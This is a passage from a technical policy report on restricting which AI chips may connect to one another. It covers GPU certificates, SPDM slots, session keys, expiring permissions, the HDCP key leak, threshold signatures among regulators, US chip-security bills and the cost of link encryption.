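| Firmware-signing key | Shows that firmware comes from the maker | The maker keeps the private half, and the chip can check its signatures | Usually the life of the chip |
| Session key | Encrypts one link | The two ends agree it, or a trusted manager supplies it | One session |
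| Authorising key (proposed) | Signs permissions to connect | An authority would keep the private half | As long as chips accept it |

Each chip would hold only the public half of the authorising key, which it would use to check the signatures on permissions. An owner who broke open a chip and read everything in it still could not sign a permission, because the private half would never be there. But an owner who could replace the public half with one from their own key pair could sign any permission and the chip would accept it. The chip therefore has to protect the public half from being changed, but not from being read. The maker could do this by including it in the signed firmware.

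If a thief stole the authorising key, the maker could release firmware with a new public half. Chips that stayed on the old firmware would still accept the thief's signatures.

### NVIDIA's certificates and checks

On an H100, the device certificate is one of a chain of five, as Gu and colleagues describe. NVIDIA's root certificate is at the top, followed by certificates for the GPU model and for the unit that provisions the chips. Below these are the device certificate and a certificate for the attestation key, which the GPU signs with its own identity key. A customer checks a GPU in five steps:

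1. A program called a verifier, in the customer's virtual machine, collects the two lowest certificates from the GPU and the others from the driver.
2. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, so that a tampered driver cannot supply a false one.
3. It checks each signature and asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It requests the GPU's attestation report, which contains 64 measurements, and checks the signature.
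5. It downloads signed reference values for that version of the driver and firmware from NVIDIA, and compares them with the report.

Customers can instead send the evidence to NVIDIA's online verification service, which checks it and returns a signed result. NVIDIA collects the IP address and unique identity of each GPU that uses the service, so it may already have a partial record of where its GPUs are, which would interest a regulator. In 2025, NVIDIA announced that customers would need an account and an access key for this service and for revocation checks.

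NVIDIA's revocation service has covered H100 certificates since July 2023 and NVLink switch certificates since August 2024, according to NVIDIA's *Releases* (2025). It also covers the certificates for the reference values. If NVIDIA revokes one of those, the customer has to switch to a different driver or firmware version (NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*).

A hospital can check whether a GPU's certificate has been revoked and, if so, refuse to send it data. But a company that owns its GPUs can ignore the result, as it can ignore an attestation report, and the check doesn't stop a GPU with a revoked certificate from working with the GPUs around it.

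Genuine GPUs can also fail the checks. NVIDIA can repair some Hopper GPUs by blowing fuses that switch off faulty memory channels, which changes the GPU's measurements. Older drivers did not recognise the change, so the repaired GPUs failed attestation. Users could solve this by updating the driver. If chips automatically enforced rules about which other chips they could work with, a similar mistake could remove working GPUs from a training run.

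### Could a regulator install its own certificate?

An SPDM device can have up to eight slots for certificate chains. DMTF says the maker fills slot 0 and an administrator can claim ownership of the device by installing another chain in one of the other slots. An operator might do this so that it could still recognise its existing devices by the certificates it installed if someone later stole the maker's signing key, according to a draft from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs.

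CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* describes how the group's open-source security design manages certificates for a chip's keys. Certificate slot 0 belongs to the chip's maker, slot 2 to the owner and slot 3 to a tenant, such as a cloud customer. To fill slot 2, the owner first checks the maker's certificate and sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a signed request containing that number and one of its public keys. The owner then issues a certificate for the key and sends it to the chip. The chip stores the certificate only if the sender is authorised to fill that slot.

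Slot 1 is unused, so a regulator's certificate could go there. The regulator would also need its own credential to stop the owner from filling the slot. The design uses three credentials, and the SPDM standard for authorising such commands has room for at least eight. DMTF published that standard only in December 2025 (DMTF, *All Published Versions of DSP0289*, 2025).

A certificate in a slot only lets a chip prove something about itself. Enforcing the peer rule would also take firmware that requires a regulator's certificate from every neighbour. An owner would then gain nothing by deleting the certificate, because the chip would lose its permission to connect.

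If GPU 3's certificate stated that it belongs to group 12, other members could check the group number and signature without storing a list of members. Replacing a broken GPU would then require only one new certificate, whereas a signed list would have to be updated on every chip. But the broken GPU's certificate would remain valid. To exclude that GPU, the regulator would have to issue new certificates to all the other members and have them reject the old ones.

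A regulator could also tie its certificate to approved firmware. The Open Compute Project's draft lets an issuer choose a key that the chip derives partly from its firmware. If the owner installs different firmware, the key changes and the certificate stops working. The certificate works again if the owner reinstalls the approved version, so the regulator would need to revoke it if that version turned out to have a flaw. The draft does not cover revocation.

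NVIDIA's networking products do not yet support these ways of managing keys. NVIDIA (2025) says their external security chips do not support third-party certificates. The switch chip for NVLink 6 can now attest to its identity and firmware, but it uses SPDM 1.1 (NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*), which lacks the commands for installing certificates that were added in SPDM 1.2. NVIDIA's GPUs may differ, and the company could add support in later products.

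### Sharing keys within a group

Once the chips have accepted one another, they need session keys. If each pair has its own key, a group of n chips needs

n(n − 1)/2 keys,

or 2,556 for a rack of 72. Each chip stores only 71 of these, which take up about 2 kB. Replacing one chip is easy, because each of the other 71 deletes one key and agrees a new one with the replacement. The remaining 2,485 keys stay the same.

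A single group key takes less storage, and a chip can encrypt data once for everyone. However, the key has to change whenever a chip leaves, or that chip could keep reading the group's traffic. It should also change when a chip joins, in case the newcomer's owner has recorded earlier traffic. In a rack of 72, one chip could generate the new key and send 71 encrypted copies. Larger groups could arrange their keys in a tree, where each key is shared by one branch of chips. When a chip leaves, only the keys for its branches have to change, so a group of 100,000 could distribute a new group key by broadcasting a few dozen encrypted messages to everyone.

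With a group key, the chips also have to avoid reusing an IV. If all 72 started their counters at zero, their first messages would share both a key and an IV, which would break AES-GCM. Reserving seven of the IV's 96 bits for the sender's number would prevent this and leave 89 bits for the counter.

Petrie and Aarne's scheme of one key per sender avoids that collision. A rack would have 72 keys, but the chips would have to send 5,112 encrypted copies to set them up. When a chip leaves, all the others need new keys because it has copies of their old ones.

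Pair keys are the safest choice for a peer rule. A company that extracted the session keys from one chip could read only that chip's traffic, whereas a group key would let it read all the group's traffic. Most chips exchange data with only a small fraction of the others and need keys only for those, so even a very large cluster would need far fewer than the roughly five billion keys required to cover every pair.

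### Replacing a failed chip

If GPU 5 in a group of eight fails and the company wants to use GPU 9 instead, the replacement could work like this:

1. The company reports the failure and sends the authority GPU 9's certificates.
2. The authority checks that GPU 9 is genuine and does not belong to another group.
3. It signs a new list with a higher version number, with GPU 9 in place of GPU 5.
4. The seven remaining GPUs check the signature and version number, and delete their session keys for GPU 5.
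5. They agree new keys with GPU 9.

The Meta run on 16,000 H100s, with at most about 360 unexpected hardware faults in 54 days, gives a rough idea of how often this would happen. If every fault required a new GPU, about 1.25% of the GPUs would need replacing each month:

| GPUs | Approvals per month, at most |
|---|---|
| 72, one rack | about 1 |
| 16,000 | about 200 |
| 27,500, the planned Rubin data centre | about 340 |
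| 100,000 | about 1,250 |

Newer GPUs may fail at a different rate, but even 1,250 approvals a month is only about 42 a day, which an automated service could easily handle. The delay for each approval matters more than the number of approvals, because a company with thousands of GPUs waiting for one replacement would not want to wait until business hours.

Approving spare GPUs in advance would solve this. A 16,000-GPU cluster with 160 approved spares could run for about 24 days at the Meta rate before it used them up, so the authority could approve replacements in weekly batches. The company could run the spares alongside the other GPUs, making the cluster 1% larger than intended, so the authority could count the spares towards the limit.

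False reports of failure are a bigger problem. Suppose the company reports GPUs 5 to 8 as broken when they still work. GPUs 1 to 4 install the new list and reject GPUs 5 to 8, but those four still have the old list, which includes them all, so they can keep working together as a second group. The rule would still limit the size of each group, but the company would have four more usable chips than the authority thought. To prevent this, the authority could require the company to return failed chips, or make every list expire.

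### Expiry and offline sites

To be able to withdraw a chip's permission, an authority has to issue permissions that expire unless it renews them. It cannot rely on sending chips an order to reject GPU 5, or a list of revoked chips, because the company can block the message.

Most devices that use SPDM have no clock, so they cannot tell when a certificate has expired. DMTF recommends that any dates on these devices' certificates run from 1970 to 9999, so that the devices effectively ignore the dates. A chip could request fresh approval at every restart, as Petrie proposes, but a company might avoid restarting for months. The chip could instead count the hours it has run and need fresh approval after a set number. A company could make each approval last longer by leaving the chip idle, but the chip could not train anything during that time.

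The count would have to survive a restart, so the chip would need protected storage. If the chip blew one fuse for each week of running time, 100 fuses would last just under two years. Shorter permissions would use up the fuses sooner, while longer ones would make withdrawals slower to take effect.

Offline sites may be slow to learn that a certificate has been revoked. Intel offers customers a local verifier that doesn't send evidence to NVIDIA's verification service, but the verifier still gets reference values and revocation answers from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* describes software that can store revocation answers for a set time. If a site stores an answer for 30 days and NVIDIA revokes the certificate on the first day, the site may not find out until the thirtieth.

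A peer rule could work at an offline site if staff carried the chips' requests to the authority and brought signed permissions back. A fixed set would not need these trips.

The authority's certificates must also stay valid. OPC Foundation's *Device Identity*, part of a standard for industrial equipment, warns that a device certificate may never expire while its issuer's certificate does, after which nobody can fully verify the device. If an authority's certificate expired without a replacement, working chips might fail to connect even though their owners had done nothing wrong.

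### Selling a chip

In a design for the Open Compute Project, Hillier and Zhang of NVIDIA propose a way for each owner to add its own firmware-signing key to a device. The device would then run only firmware signed by the owner, and also by the maker if the maker required it. Before selling the device, the owner would use a second key to unlock it and return it to its default state. The buyer could then install new keys without asking the maker or the seller. If an owner lost the unlocking key, the maker could clear the device during a repair.

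The maker's signature would stop an owner from removing a peer check. But the design lets the owner set the minimum firmware version, and resets it to the maker's baseline when ownership changes. A company could sell a GPU to itself on paper, then go back to firmware from before the peer check was required. To prevent this, the maker would need to keep a separate minimum version for the peer check that a change of ownership could not lower.

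The design also lets whoever first gets a device in its default state claim it. This is convenient for data centres, but an authority would have to install its key before the chip left the factory. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, for an open-source security chip, is stricter and requires the maker or the current owner to endorse the new owner's keys.

Under a peer rule, a resold GPU would keep its identity and stay on the seller's list. The buyer could not add it to a new group until the authority moved it to another list. This would slow sales of used chips, but the authority would also learn who had them.

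### What happened to HDCP

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) is a useful historical test because it was designed to make devices refuse unlicensed peers. Intel developed it to stop people copying video from the cable between devices such as a disc player and a television. A central authority licensed manufacturers and sold them keys for their devices. A player would send protected video only after checking that the receiving device had valid keys and was not on the authority's list of devices with revoked keys.

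In the original version, the authority generated every device's keys from one secret table of 40 rows and 40 columns. Each device had a public number with 20 ones and 20 zeros. Its private key was the sum of the 20 rows whose positions in the table matched the positions of the ones.

A miniature version with three rows shows how this worked. Suppose the secret table is:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
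|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Device A has the public number 110, so its private key is the sum of rows 1 and 2, which is (8, 7, 5). Device B has 011, so its private key is the sum of rows 2 and 3, which is (6, 6, 10). A uses B's public number to pick the last two entries of its own key and adds them to get 7 + 5 = 12. B uses A's public number to pick the first two entries of its own key and adds them to get 6 + 6 = 12. They now share a secret without sending it over the cable.

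But the private keys also reveal the table. Device C has the public number 101 and the private key (4, 9, 7). Adding the keys of A and C, subtracting B's and halving the result gives (3, 5, 1), which is row 1. The other rows can be found the same way.

*A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) showed that the keys from 40 suitable devices would be enough to recover the full table in seconds. Forty devices chosen at random had about a 30% chance of being enough, and 50 were almost certain to be. An attacker might not need to break open devices, because a manufacturer could license 10,000 sets of keys for $16,000.

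In 2010, somebody posted the table online. Intel confirmed that it was genuine, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. In a later talk, *The master key*, segher and Wanda said they had derived the table from public sources and cheap hardware. Anyone with the table could then generate valid keys for an unlicensed device, or work out two devices' private keys from their public numbers and decrypt the video between them.

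The revocation lists were now useless, because an attacker could replace a revoked key with a new one. Crosby and colleagues had also described a device that repeated the player's own public number back to it, so the authority could not block the device without also blocking the player.

Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* predicted that large manufacturers would keep buying licences despite the leak, since HDCP was mainly a way to shape the electronics market. A peer rule for AI chips could likewise keep some legal force after a technical failure, but it would no longer stop an operator willing to break the law.

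### Why certificates are safer, and what can still fail

NVIDIA's GPUs have individual identity keys, and NVIDIA's signatures do not reveal its signing key. An attacker who extracts the keys of 40 GPUs can therefore impersonate those 40 but cannot create new identities. Crosby and colleagues pointed out that signing HDCP's public numbers would also prevent new identities, but would still allow eavesdropping and copying because the private keys would still come from the same table. Preventing those attacks requires making each private key independently.

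Some ways of failing remain:

- **A stolen signing key.** A thief with one of NVIDIA's certificate keys could create false GPU identities. These would not be enough to join a group whose members also required the authority's signature, but a thief with the authorising key could add any genuine GPU.
- **A copied identity.** A company could extract one permitted GPU's key and load it into many other devices. The authority could revoke that identity, but only after noticing the copies.
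- **Copies kept at the factory.** If the equipment that generates identity keys also stores them, one theft could expose every chip, much as HDCP's table did.

The Open Compute Project's draft describes a partial solution to the theft of keys from the factory. After delivery, an owner can add random data to a chip's fuses, and the chip uses this data to derive a new key that the factory has never had. Under a peer rule, the authority would have to add the data instead, since an owner might keep a copy of it.

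A maker can limit the damage from a stolen signing key by using separate keys for its manufacturing sites. NVIDIA does this for the switch trays in its racks, with a root key, an intermediate certificate authority at headquarters and separate authorities for its manufacturing sites. If a thief stole one site's key, NVIDIA could revoke that site's certificate and keep the root key. But genuine trays from that site would then fail certificate checks until they received new certificates.

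### When an algorithm weakens

All these certificates depend on signatures that nobody can forge. If someone found a way to calculate private keys from public ones, an attacker could impersonate a GPU without opening it, sign firmware as NVIDIA, or sign permissions as the authority.

The authority could switch to a new algorithm through a firmware update, but the check on the firmware itself would be much harder to fix. A chip's earliest startup code is permanent, and it contains or controls the check on the first firmware the chip loads. If that check uses a broken algorithm, an attacker can sign firmware that removes the peer rule, so the maker has to include a stronger algorithm before manufacture.

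Replacing a chip's identity is also difficult. Firmware might be able to derive a new key from the secret in the fuses, but someone would have to certify that the new key belonged to that chip. The old key can sign the new one while the old key's signature algorithm is still secure. Once that algorithm is broken, an attacker could forge the signature, so staff might have to visit the data centre and certify each chip in person.

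The best-known threat of this kind is a large quantum computer, which could calculate private keys from public ones for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, two of the most widely used types. In August 2024, NIST published three post-quantum standards meant to withstand attacks by such a computer.

SPDM 1.4, from May 2025, added ML-KEM for agreeing session keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures, according to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025). This version also gives each signature algorithm its own bank of up to eight certificate slots, so a chip can hold both old and new certificates during a changeover. A peer rule would then need to make chips refuse the old algorithm, because an operator could otherwise choose it.

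SPDM 1.4 cannot combine an old and a new algorithm in one exchange. Some designers prefer to combine them because an attacker then has to break both, which protects against an undiscovered flaw in the new algorithm.

Hardware has changed more slowly than the standard. In December 2025, NVIDIA (2025) listed only SPDM 1.1 and one elliptic-curve signature algorithm, which is not post-quantum, for its network devices. If chips on sale today have the same limitation in their permanent startup code, replacing the chips may be the only complete fix.

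## Who would hold the authorising keys?

The holder of an authorising key would decide which chips may connect, and so would have power over everyone whose chips accept the key's signatures. Nobody has such a key today. The chip maker or the operator could hold it, but each has its own interest in the outcome. A national regulator would be more independent, but foreign buyers would have good reason to avoid chips that it controls. The most promising arrangement is to split the power among several parties and require a set number of them to sign, though this works only if they also control the firmware.

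### Who has the power now

NVIDIA signs its GPUs' certificates and firmware, so it could change how all of them handle links to neighbouring chips. The operator uses its cabling and fabric manager to decide what connects.

Governments hold no keys, but they can give orders to the chipmaker. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that the US government sets policy and that NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully. A US law on which chips may link to each other could therefore apply to any NVIDIA GPU that accepts new firmware, including GPUs that foreign companies own.

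### Giving the key to one party

NVIDIA could start soonest, because it already runs signing and revocation services. It could admit any chip to any group, or reject it, without anyone else's agreement. It could already do this through firmware, so the key would add little technical power, but it would add a lot of commercial power because customers would need NVIDIA's approval whenever they replaced a GPU. NVIDIA would also have a financial reason to be lenient with its largest buyers. Anyone who stole the key could enlarge any group. If NVIDIA lost the key, groups would keep working with their last member lists until a firmware update installed a new key. The US government might accept this arrangement, but China probably would not, given what Huang said about complying with US policy.

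An operator that held the key could approve every chip it owned, so the rule would not restrict it and a regulator would gain nothing. Chip owners would still like this arrangement, because a stolen GPU could not join another group without the right signature. A thief who took the key could remove that protection, and an operator that lost the key might be unable to replace its own broken GPUs.

A national regulator has no chips to sell, so it is a more natural enforcer. It could raise or lower a company's limit, or let the company's permissions lapse. Foreign intelligence agencies would want the regulator's key. A thief could use it to approve a huge cluster or to sabotage other people's clusters. Chips accept only lists with a higher version number than the last one, so a thief could sign a list with the highest possible number. Any chip that installed it would reject every later genuine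 list. Chips could guard against this by accepting only small increases in the version number.

Losing the regulator's key would do the most damage if permissions expire. If each permission lasted 90 days and start dates were evenly spread, half of the country's clusters would lose permission within 45 days of the key's loss. The regulator could keep backup copies, but each copy would give thieves another target.

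Domestic companies would have to accept their regulator's key, while foreign buyers could look for other chips. One compromise is for the maker to install the key of the country where it sells each chip. This would help against smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that US lawmakers worry about chips reaching China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, and that Huang told them he believes that smuggling is happening. A GPU smuggled this way would still need approval from the country of sale to join a new group. But that country could approve clusters of any size, which would not satisfy a US government trying to limit them.

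An international body could hold the keys and apply the same rule in every country. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that countries would eventually need such a body anyway, to agree on a trusted design, oversee chip production and keep a register of chips and data centres. If it held the only key, it could stop any member from building larger clusters, but every country would be affected at once if that key were stolen or lost. The nearest model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, can inspect reactors but cannot switch them off. States would probably be as reluctant to give an outside body direct control over their data centres as over their reactors.

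### Three signatures out of five

Splitting the power between several parties prevents one stolen or lost key from being a single point of failure. Petrie and colleagues would have chips accept new firmware only if *k* out of *n* authorised parties had signed it, and the same method would work for member lists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar safeguard for any verification tool that can also enforce rules.

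Suppose that the five parties are the US, Chinese and EU regulators, an international body and an association of chip owners, and that any three must sign. A company wants to replace GPU 5, which has failed, with GPU 9 in its group of eight:

1. The company sends all five parties a new member list, version 13.
2. Each party checks that GPU 9 is genuine and belongs to no other group.
3. The US, the EU and the owners' association sign. China refuses, and the international body does not reply.
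4. The company delivers the list and the three signatures to its GPUs.
5. Each GPU checks the signatures against the five public keys in its firmware, counting each party once. It finds three valid signatures and a higher version number than before, so it accepts GPU 9.

A thief who stole the US key could supply only one of the three required signatures. If two parties lost their keys, the other three could still approve lists.

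The threshold trades off the risk of theft against the risk of loss. Suppose that over ten years each key has a 5% chance of being stolen and a separate 5% chance of being lost, that the keys are independent, and that one thief ends up with all the stolen ones.

| Signatures needed | Chance that the thief can approve a list | Chance that the parties no longer can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
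| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

In practice, the risks would not be fully independent. If all five parties kept their keys in the same model of security device, one flaw might expose every key.

Requiring three signatures also makes it harder to obtain two conflicting lists. If only two were required, the company could ask one pair of parties to approve GPUs 1 to 4 with four new chips, and another pair to approve GPUs 5 to 8 with four others. It would then have two groups of eight where the rule allowed one. If three are required, any two sets of signers share at least one party, so this cannot happen if every party signs only one list per version. A single dishonest party could still make it possible by signing both lists. If four were required, one dishonest party would not be enough,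 because any two sets of signers would share at least three parties. The parties could also publish everything they sign, so that the others would notice a conflict.

Officials from several governments could not review every broken GPU in a large cluster. Three parties could instead sign a limited authorisation that lets an automated service replace chips in a group but not enlarge it. A thief with the service's key might swap in a smuggled chip, but could not raise the limit on the group's size.

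This arrangement fails if NVIDIA can still sign firmware alone, because it could release a version that ignores the five keys, so the threshold has to cover firmware too. NVIDIA would probably object to waiting for foreign officials' signatures before it could fix an ordinary bug. Petrie and colleagues' design could avoid that delay because it runs the rule on a separate secure processor. NVIDIA could keep sole control of the GPU's own firmware, while changes to the secure processor would need several signatures.

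### China's backdoor accusation

Buyers already fear that a foreign government could control chips they have paid for. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a GPU it had designed for China to comply with US export rules. A backdoor is a hidden way around a device's security. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claimed that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. Its announcement gave no technical evidence of a backdoor.

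NVIDIA denied the accusation. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post that NVIDIA's chips have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and that building them in would help hackers and hostile governments. He cited the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen to calls. A researcher found a way to evade the system, few people wanted the phones, and the government abandoned the project within a few years. Splitting the key did little to reassure the public, because the same government held both halves.

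Reber's objection to kill switches also applies to permissions that expire, because an authority could disable a company's high-speed links by refusing to renew its permissions. The objection is much weaker against a fixed set, which nobody can change after the sale.

NVIDIA has since become more willing to track chips. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for US government audits, and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA can still truthfully deny having a kill switch, but foreign buyers now have more reason to worry about tracking.

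### Can open designs and a permanent baseline reassure buyers?

To address fears of backdoors, Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design of the secure processor for anyone to audit. Owners could compile firmware updates themselves from public source code. Petrie and colleagues would also monitor the supply chain, for instance through random inspections, because auditing the design cannot establish that a factory followed it.

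Aarne and Petrie warn that even experts may miss a subtle weakness in a published design. They mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency (NSA) weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. The suspicion about DES was partly wrong. Many people distrusted the cipher's central tables, which turned out to protect it against an attack that outside researchers did not publish until 1990. But the designers had kept their reasons secret, so the distrust lasted well over a decade. Aarne and Petrie therefore want countries to justify each design choice to one another, or to design the most sensitive parts together from scratch.

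Rival blocs that cannot cooperate so closely could each make their own processor, with all data passing through both. The chip would lock down if the two processors produced different results, which would stop either bloc from using a backdoor in its own processor to break the rule. But a bloc could use a backdoor to make the results differ on purpose, which would give it a kill switch. Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc make the protective case for the other's chips. They advise against having each bloc make the other's processor, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism that would let it restrict its rival's chips.

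Owners would get their strongest protection from the permanent baseline firmware, which only limits cluster size. Aarne and Petrie call it a fallback and a "bill of rights". If no update can tighten that limit, buyers know when they buy the chips the strictest limit any authority can later impose.

However, regulators could not tighten the baseline even for good reasons. Suppose the baseline allows 64 chips, and better training methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. After four years, 64 chips could do what once took about 5,200. The baseline firmware might also have a security flaw, and withdrawing the firmware would break the promise to owners. A safer promise would make the limit permanent but let the parties replace the code that enforces it. Since the code would be public, owners could check that the new version was no stricter.

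The effect of a disagreement between the parties depends on whether permissions expire by default. Suppose four of the five parties must sign. If permissions expire unless renewed, any two parties can shut down a country's large clusters by refusing to sign. If permissions continue by default, ending them takes four signatures. Aarne and Petrie consider extending the life of existing rules during a disagreement. This would protect owners, but an authority that relies on expiry to withdraw permissions would lose its main means of enforcement during a deadlock.

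### Surveillance and competition

A regulator that approves connections could also spy on companies. Petrie and colleagues respond that their processor would report nothing without the owner's permission and review, and that it should work even at a site with no outside network connection. This would prevent secret data collection, but a regulator that approves every member list would still learn how many chips a company has, how often they fail and when the company expands. Setting a maximum cluster size instead would reveal much less, because the chips check the limit among themselves.

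Consent also does little to protect a company that cannot get chips without consenting. The neoclouds that must use Fleet Intelligence can refuse only by giving up NVIDIA's GPUs.

The competition problem arises mainly if the chip maker holds the key. NVIDIA's GPUs could reject another company's switches or network cards as unapproved, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the reason was security or commercial advantage. HDCP, the video-cable system, had a similar effect on the electronics market. Even a law that treated all makers equally might favour NVIDIA. Aarne and Petrie point out that a maker may integrate its security features so tightly with its other proprietary systems that governments could not easily require rivals to copy them.

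Open designs answer this objection better than they answer the fear of backdoors, because any maker can use them. An independent authority could also accept certificates from every maker that meets a published standard, so NVIDIA would not decide whose chips count as genuine. This would stop the peer rule from becoming another barrier to competitors, though it would not open NVLink itself to them.

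### What would US bills require?

US bills on chip security mainly concern where chips are, and none appears to require control over which chips can link to each other. The most relevant is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, which must help show whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be hardware, firmware, software or periodic visits by auditors. Restricting chips to working within a fixed set would not meet this requirement on its own, because a smuggled pod would not reveal its location.

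The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The House passed its version of the annual defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). In November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that might be added to the Senate's version (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026, drawing on coverage by MIT Technology Review). Rehman expected the final text in December.

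The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, has called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. NVIDIA has not confirmed this, and Foster said the representatives never put it in writing.

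Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, which would come closer to a peer rule. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect, so somebody would have to hold the key used to sign the licences. The effect would depend on what "connect" means. If a licence only let a GPU join a network, the bill would resemble the operating licence that CNAS prefers, and a company could combine any number of licensed GPUs. Under a peer rule, the licence would have to specify which other GPUs each GPU may connect to.

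### Encryption can blind inspectors

An authority that signs member lists learns which chips belong to a group but cannot read their messages. Anyone who holds the session keys can read everything the chips send each other, including the model. This is a good reason for the authority to sign the lists and leave the session keys to the chips.

But secret session keys are a problem for inspectors monitoring the network. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with an AI agreement. One uses security features inside the chips, including confidential computing. Another uses network taps, devices vetted by both sides that intercept data passing between chips. Inspectors would check whether this data matches the work the company has declared. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the taps collect only ciphertext, so using the chips' security features could make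 the taps ineffective. Encryption would not affect some of the other methods, such as power meters and interviews with staff.

The conflict is less serious for a peer rule than for rules about what a company trains. To enforce a peer rule, inspectors mainly need to know which chips exchange data and how much. A tap can measure the amount and often read the addresses without a key. To check whether a company trained a model on forbidden data, inspectors would have to read the contents of the traffic.

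The simplest solution is to give inspectors the session keys, but it is also the most dangerous. With those keys, the inspectors could forge messages as well as read them. Anyone who broke into their systems could steal the company's models.

Chips could instead release each key after they had stopped using it. Inspectors could then decrypt recorded traffic but could not interfere with live traffic. They could not record everything, because a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs can send about 16 TB a second into the data-centre network, or 1.4 million TB a day, but they could record one second at a random moment. To protect the company's secrets, they could analyse this sample on a small cluster that both sides had physically secured, as Baker and colleagues propose for their taps.

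Another option is to authenticate the traffic without encrypting it. Inspectors could then read everything without a key, and the tags would still let members reject data from a chip outside the group. But, as with random tag checks, the outside chip could read whatever the operator routed to it.

Petrie and colleagues' secure processor could avoid this trade-off because it handles the accelerator's data before encrypting it. It could compare the data with the company's declaration and, with the owner's consent, report only whether the two matched. This would require new hardware beside every accelerator, and inspectors would have to trust whoever signs the processor's firmware.

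## What do encryption and peer checks cost?

Checking a chip's identity when it connects adds almost no overhead. Encrypting all the traffic between Blackwell GPUs takes roughly a tenth of the link's bandwidth, which would slow most training by a few per cent. Some published tests show much larger losses, up to 61%, but these seem to come mainly from parts of confidential computing that are not needed to restrict which chips can connect.

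Most tests compare speeds with all of confidential computing on and off, so a single percentage combines the effects of encryption on the link, a slower, indirect route between the processor and the GPU, and the loss of features that don't work in confidential mode. These tests don't capture the silicon used for the cipher hardware, because the circuits are on the chip in both modes.

### The cipher and its silicon

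In 2024, before Blackwell servers were on sale, Petrie and colleagues estimated how much of an H100's computing power it would take to encrypt all its NVLink traffic. The link carries 900 GB/s in both directions together, and the GPU has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives. At about 60 operations per byte, that comes to

(9 × 10^11) × 60 = 5.4 × 10^13 operations per second.

An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple 8-bit operations per second, and encryption would take 2.7% of them. Blackwell's NVLink is twice as fast, so encrypting its traffic would take 1.08 × 10^14 operations per second. That is 5.5% of an H100's capacity but about 2.4% of a B200's, which is roughly 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second.

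This estimate is very rough. Petrie and colleagues cite Wikipedia and the chatbot Claude for the 60 operations per byte, and they leave out the authentication tag. Nearly all of the H100's 8-bit operations come from circuits that only multiply matrices and are of little use for AES. A GPU that ran the cipher as an ordinary program would have to use its much slower general-purpose units and probably lose far more than 3%.

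The estimate is only a rough upper limit, because dedicated cipher hardware should keep the loss well under 3%. A cipher circuit does many of those 60 operations at once and leaves the GPU's arithmetic units free. Blackwell has such circuits in its NVLink ports. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Daniyal Khan and colleagues at Confidential.ai found that confidential mode barely slowed the GPU's arithmetic and did not increase its power use.

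NVIDIA has not published how much of the chip the encryption circuits take up, but it is probably very little. A circuit that encrypts 16 bytes per clock cycle at 1.5 GHz handles 24 GB/s, so a 1.8 TB/s link needs 75 of them. If each circuit has half a million logic gates, with four transistors per gate, the total is 150 million transistors, or about 0.07% of the 208 billion in a Blackwell GPU. Even if this estimate is ten times too low, the circuits would take up less than 1% of the chip.

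Adding encryption outside the GPU would be harder. In Petrie and colleagues' design, all traffic passes through a separate secure processor, which would need its own encryption hardware and connections as fast as the GPU's. They list as open questions how much board space and power this would take and how much delay it would add.

### Extra bytes on the wire

AES-GCM does not make the data longer, but each tag takes up space on the link. On PCIe, IDE adds a 4-byte prefix and a 12-byte tag to each packet. For a packet carrying 256 bytes of data, the addition is

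(4 + 12) / 256 = 6.25%.

The standard also lets up to eight packets share one tag. Each packet still needs its own prefix, so the addition falls to

(4 + 12/8) / 256 ≈ 2.1%.

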